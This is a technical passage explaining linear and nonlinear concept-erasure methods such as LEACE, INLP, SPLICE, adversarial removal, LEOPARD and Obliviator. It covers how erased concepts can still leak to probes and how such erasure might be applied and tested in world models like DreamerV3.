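LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula. It relies on the theorem that a representation linearly guards c exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with c.

For a binary concept, the link to group means is easy to check. If a fraction p of samples have c = +1, then

Cov(xᵢ, c) = 2p(1 − p)(mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻),

where mᵢ⁺ and mᵢ⁻ are the average values of coordinate i in the two groups. The covariance is zero only if the averages match. *LEACE* then uses Jensen's inequality to show that matching averages are enough. Under a convex loss, replacing each sample's score by its group's average score never raises the expected loss. If the two groups have the same average state, any linear score also has the same average in both, so a constant guess does at least as well.

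An eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b changes the cross-covariance from σ to Pσ. Linear guardedness therefore requires Pσ = 0. This determines which direction P must delete but leaves a choice about what the other coordinates look like afterwards. LEACE picks the eraser with the smallest mean squared change to the states. For a single concept variable and an invertible Σ, it is

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ],

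where μ is the mean state. Equivalently, LEACE rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, projects orthogonally, and undoes the rescaling. In the example:

- σᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 2/3.
- The fraction in the formula equals x₁ − 0.5x₂.
- LEACE subtracts this from the first coordinate and returns (0.5x₂, x₂).

LEACE thus replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, while orthogonal projection returns (0, x₂). The mean squared change is 1.5 for LEACE and 2 for orthogonal projection. Both outputs hold the same information, since x₂ determines both. But with LEACE, a later layer trained on the original states still receives a plausible value in place of x₁. The two methods would agree if the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for standardised data.

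For concepts with more than two values, LEACE removes at most one dimension fewer than the number of values. In an experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

### When a permitted direction lies close

Suppose an encoder represents c along a unit vector v and a permitted feature along a unit vector q, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that a linear map P that keeps q exactly and deletes v must have norm at least

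(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2).

The norm of P is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. P sends q − ρv, which has length √(1 − ρ²), to q, which has length 1, so its norm is at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This bound is 2.29 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.09 at ρ = 0.99. When ρ is 1 or −1, the two features lie on the same line and no such map exists.

Stretching matters because it can also amplify noise and other features in the latent states. At ρ = 0.99, it multiplies the variance of noise along q − ρv by 50. An orthogonal projection never stretches anything, but it shrinks the permitted feature to 44% of its length at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Approximate erasure only partly relieves this tradeoff. At ρ = 0.9, for any map that stretches nothing, the error in preserving q plus 0.9 times the amount of v that remains must be at least 0.56.

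Samanta and colleagues also measured the damage to other features in small autoencoders that compress 16 features into four numbers. They fixed two features, A and B, in opposite directions and used LEACE to remove B. Across 30 models, the AUROC for detecting B in the output fell from 0.853 to 0.502, but the mean squared error on A rose from 0.020 to 0.044. A and B occurred independently, so the error on A rose only because the two features lay on the same line. This result is consistent with the LEACE theorem, which guarantees linear guardedness and the smallest average edit, but not the preservation of any particular feature.

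A variant called SPLICE protects a chosen feature. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also require the eraser to leave the state's covariance with a permitted variable unchanged. If that variable is u in the two-number example, the covariance to preserve is (1, 1), and SPLICE returns (x₂, x₂). The direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 0), so the bound is 1.41, and SPLICE's map has exactly that norm. But e, which originally affected only the second coordinate, now affects both.

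The restricted area may also involve many variables. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an entire second embedding as the concept. If the two embeddings have the same width and an invertible cross-covariance matrix, the only linear map that meets the LEACE condition sends everything to zero, even when all the covariances are small. Removing a field of science with hundreds of measurable properties could therefore erase much of a 192-number latent state, though nobody appears to have tried this on a world model.

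### When the permitted feature is correlated with c

Features that occur together in the data can also be hard to separate, whatever their directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a classifier that predicted the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's dialect as the restricted concept. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated, ran INLP on the classifier's hidden layer, and retrained its last layer. The fairness gap in the table is the difference between dialect groups in how often the classifier correctly recognises a given sentiment.

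| Share of one dialect among positive tweets | Accuracy before / after INLP | Fairness gap before / after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.38 / 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.15 |

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the last two rows, because the original classifier could use dialect as a clue to sentiment. But accuracy was 0.76 when dialect gave no such clue, so a fall to 0.67 suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment itself.

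*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that part of this conflict is inherent. Suppose samples are either dense or light, and dense samples have c = +1 more often than light ones do. Global guardedness requires the +1 and −1 samples to have the same mean state overall. Conditional guardedness requires their means to match among the dense samples and, separately, among the light ones. If these shared means are a for dense samples and b for light ones, the overall means for c = +1 and c = −1 differ by β(a − b), where β is the fraction of +1 samples that are dense minus the fraction of −1 samples that are dense. Since β isn't zero, both conditions can hold only if a = b, and then no linear predictor can recover density.

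A linear probe can sometimes recover a concept after global erasure. Suppose the latent state is (u, c), where c is the restricted concept. Each variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two agree in 80% of samples. LEACE returns (u − 0.6c, 0). The first coordinate has mean zero for both values of c, so a logistic regression fitted to all samples gives each one the same score. But among samples with u = +1, the coordinate is 0.4 when c = +1 and 1.6 when c = −1, so a linear probe trained only on those samples predicts c perfectly. Even on the full population, a hand-set cut-off at zero classifies c with 80% accuracy. This accuracy doesn't violate the theorem, because classification accuracy isn't a convex loss.

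The same paper found this kind of leakage in real data. In chest X-ray embeddings, the presence of a chest tube was strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and leaked about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE did. However, the variant does not hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

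### Where the eraser goes in a world model

None of these experiments applied an eraser to a world model, so the options below are extrapolations unless stated otherwise. However, linear predictors do work on the latents of such models. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), for example, compares Dreamer, LeWorldModel and a newer model by fitting linear regressions from their latents to the states of the agent, objects and distractors, though it doesn't erase anything.

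In LeWorldModel the embedding is the whole latent state, so an eraser could be placed between the encoder and the predictor. There it would process only embeddings computed from real images. A predictor trained on the original embeddings may still output embeddings that vary with c, for instance if it can infer c from the actions, so the eraser would have to process predicted embeddings too. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads concepts from both encoded and predicted LeWorldModel states, and a similar probe could check both for c.

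In DreamerV3, erasing c from zₜ alone can leave c in hₜ, as can attaching an adversary only to zₜ, so the designer would apply r to the full pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) after the state updates at each time step. If only the reward or the policy receives the erased copy, the world model runs as before and still uses c. If the erased state goes back into the recurrent network, every later state changes, and an eraser fitted to the original rollouts may no longer match them. The designer would then have to run the model with the eraser, collect the new states and refit the eraser to them.

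Fitting one eraser to all time steps pooled together can also miss c. Suppose some coordinate averages higher in the +1 samples than in the −1 samples just after heating, and lower by the same amount two steps later. With equal numbers of states from both steps, the pooled covariance between the coordinate and c is zero, so LEACE leaves the coordinate alone. A probe given the time step can then read c from that coordinate. Fitting a separate eraser for each stage of an experiment would avoid this but needs more labelled data.

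Erasing a concept at only one layer of a deep network can also fail. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from one transformer block's output at every token position, leaving the later blocks unchanged. After one more attention sub-layer, a linear predictor could recover the measure nearly as well as without erasure.

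Concept scrubbing, introduced in *LEACE*, deals with this by erasing at every layer:

1. Fit LEACE to the states entering the first layer.
2. Apply it, and run the erased states through that layer.
3. Fit the next eraser to the states that come out, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each erasure changes the states that later layers receive. Erasers fitted independently on the unedited model could fail when applied together.

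The paper tested scrubbing on language models, with part of speech as the concept. It fitted the erasers on about 4 million tokens and evaluated them on another 4 million. One control removed random subspaces of the same size. The comparison method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses an orthogonal projection and ignores correlations between coordinates. The table gives prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better) for four of the seven models.

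| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word-piece frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and the random control supports this. But after LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each word piece. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model that bad. Some of the extra loss probably comes from frozen layers receiving states they were never trained on, and a world model scrubbed without retraining would have the same problem.

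In early scrubbing runs, LEACE made the size of the hidden states diverge at certain layers of some models, while SAL never did. Mixing the two projections until the total variance was no higher than before erasure fixed this. The mixture still guards c, since both projections delete σ. In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot raise the total variance of the data used to fit it, so the growth presumably came from numerical error or from states unlike the fitting data. A recurrent world model applies the same networks repeatedly, so such growth has more chances to build up.

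### What to refit

Erasure changes the input of every component after it. In DreamerV3, erasing c from sₜ and feeding the result back into the recurrent network would affect that network, the transition predictor, the decoder, the reward and continuation heads, and the policy. The transition predictor also needs new targets, because it learned to predict latents that contained c. If the erased copy goes only to the policy, only the policy needs refitting.

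The two-number example shows how much refitting can matter. Before erasure, the best linear estimate of density is (x₁ + x₂)/3, with a mean squared error of 0.33. If the linear head is frozen at these weights, the error rises to 0.56 after orthogonal projection and 0.50 after LEACE. SPLICE also gives 0.56, because it passes on more noise. After the head is refitted, all three methods give 0.50.

Holstege and colleagues prove the general version of that last result. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear model refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one, provided the best fit is unique. With a frozen or regularised layer, the predictions usually differ. LEACE needed no refitting in the example because the head was already the least-squares optimum, and the same is true of any least-squares head fitted on the same data. A decoder or a policy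 is nonlinear, so it has no similar guarantee.

Refitting a classifier after erasure can bring back some of the behaviour that erasure reduced. In the biography experiment in *LEACE*, erasing gender lowered accuracy on professions from 79.3% to 77.3% and the fairness gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap here is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their profession. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The gap is measured within each profession, and global erasure provides no guarantee at that level.

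The encoder should stay frozen while the downstream parts train. If gradients from a decoder's loss reached the encoder through a fixed eraser, training could move c into a direction that the eraser doesn't delete. For fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained only the last layer after INLP. Erasing a concept from a network's inputs seems to slow the learning of that concept. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) concludes that LEACE reliably makes features harder to learn, but not that it makes them unlearnable.

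### States that a new policy visits

LEACE's guarantee holds for the distribution of states used to fit it. Even a fresh sample from that distribution will have slightly different group means, and a new policy can change the distribution much more. If σ_new is the cross-covariance between the latent state and c under the new policy, erasure changes it to Pσ_new. For a binary concept and an invertible Σ, Pσ_new is zero only if σ_new is a scalar multiple of the original σ, possibly zero.

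A harmless-looking change can break this in the (u, c) example. The eraser returned u − 0.6c, which balanced the two groups across dense and light samples. If the retrained policy starts choosing only dense samples, the output is always 0.4 or 1.6, and a linear layer can read c without error, even though the encoder and eraser haven't changed.

New states can also vary in directions that were constant in the fitting data. LEACE leaves these directions unchanged because they have no covariance to remove. If a new reagent makes c visible in one of them, LEACE won't remove that signal. A curious agent is especially likely to find such cases.

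A designer can test for this by collecting states under the new policy and computing Pσ_new. Updating the eraser takes little compute, since LEACE needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate as states arrive. But the designer then has to refit the downstream parts, and the refitted policy may visit different states again. Each round also requires measurements of c for the newly visited samples, so someone has to keep studying the restricted property to keep it out of the model.

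## Why an erased concept can still be read by a nonlinear probe

A latent state can fully encode a concept that no linear test can detect. Suppose the laboratory's agent heats or cools each sample at random. Let x₁ be +1 for heating and −1 for cooling, and let x₂ be +1 if the instrument reading rises and −1 if it falls. The reading follows the temperature when c = +1 and moves the opposite way when c = −1, so c = x₁·x₂. If both values of c are equally common, x₁ and x₂ are independent of each other, and neither alone gives any information about c.

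The latent state (x₁, x₂) then takes four values with equal probability:

| x₁ | x₂ | c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both classes have a mean state of (0, 0), so the state already linearly guards c under the definition in *LEACE*. The cross-covariance between the state and c is zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A logistic regression learns weights of zero and gives every sample a 50% chance of being +1. Any other weights give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the scores in each class are symmetric around zero.

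But multiplying the two coordinates recovers c, so the state holds a full bit of information about it. A neural network can also recover c without multiplying, because c equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which takes only two hidden ReLU units (units that output max(0, v) for input v) to compute.

A hand-set rule that outputs +1 only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 still gets three of the four points right. Like the hand-set cut-off in the previous section, this doesn't contradict the theorem.

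### A four-way choice is nonlinear enough

Ravfogel and colleagues used the same arrangement of four clusters in their work on log-linear guardedness to show how an ordinary classifier can undo linear erasure. A four-class classifier with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1) gives a sample at (1, 1) the raw scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0. These scores are linear in the state, so a linear probe on them would also fail. But the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities, is nonlinear, and with α = 3 it gives the first class a probability of 0.995. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, and the first and third classes always mean c = +1.

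Passing a state through LEACE isn't enough to make a two-class output safe, despite their reassuring theorem about two-class classifiers. The theorem defines guardedness using models that output only two probability values, one on each side of a cut-off, and the 75% rule above breaks that condition. A two-class head that outputs "yes" only at (1, 1) would reveal 0.31 bits about c.

Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies, then searched for linear classifiers whose predicted labels revealed as much about gender as possible. With four to eight labels, they recovered almost all of the gender information. In a separate test on pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession leaked much less than classifiers built to leak.

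A policy that chooses among four actions is also a four-class classifier. By extrapolation, the laboratory's agent could treat +1 and −1 samples differently even though its input passed a linear test. Training would favor this if c helped the agent earn reward.

### Classifiers trained after the adversary

Adversarial training uses a nonlinear adversary, which could in principle detect a product. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether an adversary's near-chance accuracy means the information is gone. The encoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and its final state represented a tweet. One small network predicted the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with one hidden layer predicted the author's race, gender or age group, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against it. The race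 labels were estimates based on location and word use, so they largely reflected dialect.

After training the encoder, Elazar and Goldberg froze it and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its outputs. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. The data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, after adversarial training |
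|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversaries had ended close to 50%. In the first row, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0% on the same encoder. The attacker had no more capacity than the adversary, so a shortage of hidden units can't explain the gap. More likely, the attacker did better because it could train to completion on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained on one that kept changing.

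Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. For race in the sentiment task, enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000 raised attackers' accuracy slightly, to between 56.2% and 58.1%. Tripling the adversary's weight λ raised it to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Training against five adversaries at once gave the lowest attacker accuracy, 54.8%, but with ten the encoder never learned the task. Different settings worked for other attributes. For age, setting λ = 5 reduced attackers' accuracy to 53.2%, but also lowered accuracy on mentions by 3.5 points.

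To locate the leak, they also combined the word embeddings from one encoder with the LSTM from another. They had trained one encoder without an adversary (the unprotected one) and the other against five adversaries (the protected one).

| | Unprotected embeddings | Protected embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected LSTM | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Protected LSTM | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing the LSTM changed the attacker's accuracy more than replacing the embeddings did, so most of the leak seems to come from the LSTM. This locates the leak only roughly, because the mixed encoders combined parts that had never trained together, and one of them leaked more than the fully unprotected encoder. In a world model, the closest counterpart of the LSTM's final state is hₜ, so there is good reason to probe hₜ as well as the image embedding.

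### Does the signal carry over to new data?

The attackers might have learned patterns specific to one dataset. Elazar and Goldberg checked this for race, and their attacker reached 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 unseen tweets. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) re-examined gender and age, using test tweets by people who didn't appear in the training data. After adversarial training, attackers still predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, both significantly above chance.

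Barrett and colleagues then applied the same attackers to text from other sources, and most of the signal disappeared. Accuracy on hotel reviews was 49.3% for gender and 50.3% for age. The largest exception was 55.1% for age on blogs. They concluded that the original attackers had mostly relied on correlations specific to one sample.

This weakens the evidence for gender and age, but it isn't evidence that adversarial training worked, because attackers trained on the encoder without an adversary also failed to work on other kinds of text. Their accuracy on age was 67.9% on the original corpus and no higher than 51.0% on blogs, reviews or social media posts.

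The re-examination also leaves open whether the encoder's states for the new texts contained the attributes. An attacker trained on tweets can fail on blogs because reading age from the states requires a different rule there, which a new attacker trained on blogs might find. In the laboratory, the policy and the reward model would keep training on the states the agent visits, so a fresh probe trained on those states is the more relevant test of leakage to them.

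### Attributes outside the training objective

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found leakage in images and medical records as well as text. They use "overlearning" for a model's tendency to learn attributes its task doesn't require. They trained networks on simple tasks and tried to hide a second attribute, using either an adversary or a penalty on the information the representation carried about the input and the attribute. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers trained on the last hidden layer.

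| Hidden attribute (task) | Majority guess | No removal | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group (patient mortality risk) | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Race (gender from a face) | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Identity (gender from a face) | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Type of scene (indoor or outdoor) | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Author (age from a tweet) | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested |

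The information penalty nearly worked for scenes, and accuracy on the indoor–outdoor task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. The tweet experiment had the worst result. Accuracy at predicting the author's age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, yet the author was still almost as easy to identify as before. Increasing the adversary's weight didn't help, and it made race easier to recover.

Even these figures understate some of the leakage. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to recognise the hidden attribute directly from the input. They then trained a small translator to convert each censored representation into that network's features, and a classifier to predict the attribute from the result. For scenes censored with adversarial training, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. By the data-processing inequality, the translator couldn't have added information about the scene, so the first classifier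 must have failed to use some of the information in the censored representation.

They also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. From these models' representations, new classifiers could distinguish four races with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost as well as from a model trained on all four races. This supports the earlier concern that leaving +1 samples out of the laboratory's training data may not keep c out of the latent state.

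### Why probes mislead as removal objectives

INLP and adversarial training both use a classifier trained to predict c to decide what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this classifier can rely on the wrong features even under ideal conditions. In the previous section's example, INLP's classifier used density because this raised its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier may use such a feature even when this doesn't raise its accuracy.

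Suppose one coordinate of the latent state is density, d = ±1, and the other, k, always has the same sign as c. In half the samples, k = ±1 and d = c. In the other half, k = ±3 and d = −c. Overall, d is independent of c, and k alone classifies every sample correctly. But a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, uses d + k because its margin is 1.41, compared with 1 for k alone. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

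INLP would therefore delete the direction (1, 1), leaving only d − k. For the samples with the larger k, this is −4 or +4, so their c can still be read from it. For all the others it is 0, so their density is lost. A second round would delete d − k as well. Removing k alone would have erased c completely and left density intact.

Adversarial training has a related problem. Kumar and colleagues describe a representation that compresses profession and gender into one number. Two compressions allow perfect prediction of profession while holding the adversary to 50% accuracy on gender. Only one is free of the gender feature, but training favors the other because it separates professions by a wider margin.

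In experiments on language inference, sentiment, tweet mentions and a synthetic task, INLP removed more of the useful features as the concept's correlation with the task grew, eventually leaving a classifier that guessed at random. When applied to a classifier that didn't use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy. On most datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the concept's own features as ordinary training did.

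Their standard for success, which differs from guardedness, is to remove the features that the concept c causes and keep the task's features, even if the task's features happen to predict c. A designer who needs independence from c would have to remove whatever predicts c from both sets of features.

### The newest replication

The same failures occur with medical images. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays and tried to remove the patient's sex from the representation. Without removal, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 for sex. After gradient reversal, the AUROC was still about 0.95 for both conditions, and probes could recover sex at all eight adversary strengths tested.

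In an exploratory comparison with a single training run per setting, probes still recovered the concept after LEACE with an AUROC of 0.96, no lower than without it. Combining LEACE with kernel features brought linear probes close to chance, but other probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.91. Obliviator, a nonlinear method, reduced probes to chance, but the AUROC for detecting the disease also fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Parikh and colleagues caution that these results don't establish general limitations of the methods.

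When testing a world model, probing only the full dataset can miss a concept that is still readable within subgroups. On Dutch census data, a method based on invertible networks lowered the AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52 across the whole population, but among people with the same occupational level it was 0.79, slightly higher than before.

The other finding is that some representations with added noise looked safe when a probe received one random draw per image, but the probe could read the concept when it received the underlying mean or repeated draws. DreamerV3 also draws its latent zₜ at random, so an agent that scans the same sample twice gets two draws.

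### A leakage test

These experiments suggest the following procedure for the laboratory:

1. Freeze the encoder and the eraser. Collect hₜ and zₜ under the agent's current policy, with several draws of zₜ for each reading. If the reward compares two latent states, give the probe both.
2. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets by physical sample, so that states from one sample never appear in two sets.
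3. Record the accuracy of always guessing the majority class in the test set.
4. Train fresh probes from several families on the erased states, such as logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks of different sizes. At least one should be larger than the adversary used in training. Choose the best on the validation set and report its test score with a confidence interval.
5. Train the same probes on the unerased states.
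6. Repeat the test separately among dense and light samples, and report the world model's prediction loss next to the probe scores.

The choice of probe can change the conclusion. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier study of adversarial removal, which had used logistic regression. Parikh and colleagues trained five probes on their tabular data (a logistic regression, a boosted tree model and three neural networks) and reported the highest score.

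Probing the state before erasure shows whether the test can detect c at all. If a probe scores 51% both before and after erasure, it may be too weak or have too little data. If it scores 90% before and 51% after, the eraser has clearly removed something. Shuffling the labels, as Barrett and colleagues did in one of their checks, guards against the opposite error of detecting c when it is absent. A sound test should score at chance on shuffled labels.

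A collapsed representation shows up as a high prediction loss, as it does during adversarial training. Parikh and colleagues included a network with a constant output, which passed their test for the removal of sex with an AUROC of 0.502 but predicted the disease only at chance level, with an AUROC of 0.500.

A numerical pass mark has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 independent test samples, a measured accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 63%. In one audit, Parikh and colleagues required the upper confidence limit on the AUROC to be at most 0.55. One model's disease scores passed with a measured AUROC of 0.515 and an upper limit of 0.540.

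### From accuracy to bits

The lower bound that a probe gives on I(c; s) follows from its error rate, e, on a balanced binary concept. Once the guess is known, the remaining uncertainty about c is at most the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong. This gives

I(c; s) ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

At 60% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.4 and h(e) is 0.971, so the state holds at least 0.03 bits about c. For Elazar and Goldberg's attackers predicting race, an accuracy of 56.0% implies at least 0.01 bits, and 63.1% implies at least 0.05. These bounds assume the measured accuracy is exact, so a cautious tester would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

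The true amount can be much larger. Suppose 20% of the laboratory's states reveal c with certainty and the rest contain nothing about it. The best probe is right 60% of the time, but the states hold 0.2 bits on average, about seven times the minimum. The probe's cross-entropy loss could reveal this, because H(c) minus the held-out loss in bits is also a lower bound. However, cross-entropy can miss information that is detectable from accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always assigns slightly more than 50% to the correct answer, which has perfect accuracy but almost the same loss as a constant guess. A tester should therefore compute both bounds and use the larger one.

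Small leaks can also add up across states. If a probe is right 60% of the time on each of 25 states from the same sample, and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. Errors on successive states of a world model would usually be correlated, so the gain would be smaller. A recurrent state can combine evidence in much the same way.

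## Methods that target nonlinear traces, and what they cost

LEACE gives the +1 and −1 samples the same average latent state. To stop a neural network from telling the two groups apart, an eraser must also make them match in every other respect, including how widely each group is spread and how its coordinates vary together. Most methods that attempt this use kernels.

### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

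A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two states as the dot product of their feature vectors, Φ(x)·Φ(y). The features can include products and powers of the original coordinates, so a linear classifier on the features can be nonlinear on the states.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended R-LACE with kernels. They still trained a projection against a classifier, but both now worked on kernel feature vectors. Computing the exact objective takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated each state's feature vector with 1,024 features. They then trained a neural network to turn each original state into one whose features match the projected ones.

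The heating example from the previous section shows how this can fail. In that example, x₁ is +1 for heating, x₂ is +1 for a rising reading, and c = x₁·x₂. Suppose the features are x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Only the third is correlated with c, so the projection sets it to zero, and the state (1, 1) becomes the feature vector (1, 1, 0). A linear classifier on the features can no longer recover c, but a nonlinear one can by multiplying the first two.

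Converting the features back into a state causes another problem, because no state has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = 0. The network can only approximate these features. The state that minimizes the paper's loss is (0.59, 0.59), and the other three states shrink by the same factor. The sign of x₁x₂ never changes, so c is as readable as before.

On GloVe word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues could predict gender with over 99% accuracy before erasure. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But the protection mostly didn't extend to other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings predicted gender with 98% accuracy. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used, and combining kernels didn't help. The edited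 vectors agreed with human judgements of word similarity almost as well as the originals, but this is weak evidence that the erasure was precise, because much of the gender information remained.

### Matching whole distributions

Another approach is to measure how far apart the two groups' distributions are and search for an edit that brings them together. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the groups' average feature vectors:

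MMD² = E[κ(s, s′)] + E[κ(t, t′)] − 2E[κ(s, t)],

where s and s′ are random states from the +1 group, and t and t′ are random states from the −1 group. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The earlier coordinate has a random sign and a size of 2 when c = +1 and 1 when c = −1. The group means match, but MMD² is 0.45 at σ = 1. At σ = 10 it falls to 0.0006, although c is just as easy to read from the coordinate. A small MMD² is therefore weak evidence that c has been removed unless σ suits the scale of the data.

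Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, minimise MMD² with a method called LEOPARD. They sum five Gaussian kernels of different widths to reduce the dependence on σ. They allow only one kind of edit, an orthogonal projection onto a chosen number of dimensions. LEOPARD worked better when they applied a version of LEACE first.

When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions of BERT representations of biographies, accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9% (always guessing the majority gender gives 53.5%), and accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When it kept only 50 dimensions, both fell to 54.1%. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks as erasers, left gender accuracy at 58.8% and 56.4%, respectively, and their profession accuracy was lower than LEOPARD's at 150 dimensions.

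On tweets, however, FaRM and KRaM did better than LEOPARD with 15 dimensions. Probes predicted the writer's race with 53.7% accuracy after either method, against 57.2% after LEOPARD, and both methods also kept more sentiment accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that linear projections are limited when a network encodes a concept nonlinearly. A projection must either keep the random-sign coordinate, which also keeps c, or delete it, which also deletes the sign. A nonlinear eraser could output just the sign.

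### Obliviator

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this comparison to concepts with any number of values. It is the squared size of the cross-covariance between the state's features and the concept's features, and with suitable kernels it is zero exactly when the state and the concept are independent. For a balanced binary concept with a linear kernel on one-hot labels, HSIC equals MMD² divided by 8.

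Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train neural networks to reduce HSIC. They measure dependence on the erased state itself, so the method gets no credit for deleting a feature that a classifier can rebuild from the others. Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

1. Train an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output z and c. The loss also rewards a high HSIC between z and the original state, the state at the start of the round, and the task labels if they are available.
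2. Find functions of z that correlate strongly with the information worth keeping and have no covariance with the concept's features. Use their values as the input to the next round.

The gradual process is meant to keep weak but useful signals from disappearing early. It also shows how much task accuracy drops with each further reduction in leakage.

After erasure with Obliviator, the strongest probe scored close to the accuracy of always guessing the majority class on all three text datasets. With the best rival method, it scored 12 to 14 points above that baseline on BERT models fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above it on frozen BERT. The 8-point gap, on biographies with frozen BERT, is larger than the 3 points Saillenfest and Lemberger had measured for KRaM. Akbari and colleagues took the highest score from several nonlinear probes, which may explain part of the difference,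 so leakage figures from separate papers are hard to compare.

The loss of profession accuracy also depended on which language model supplied the representations. With DeepSeek's representations and access to profession labels, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss. Akbari and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the loss comes from how a particular model arranges information, and not necessarily from a real link between gender and profession.

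### MANCE

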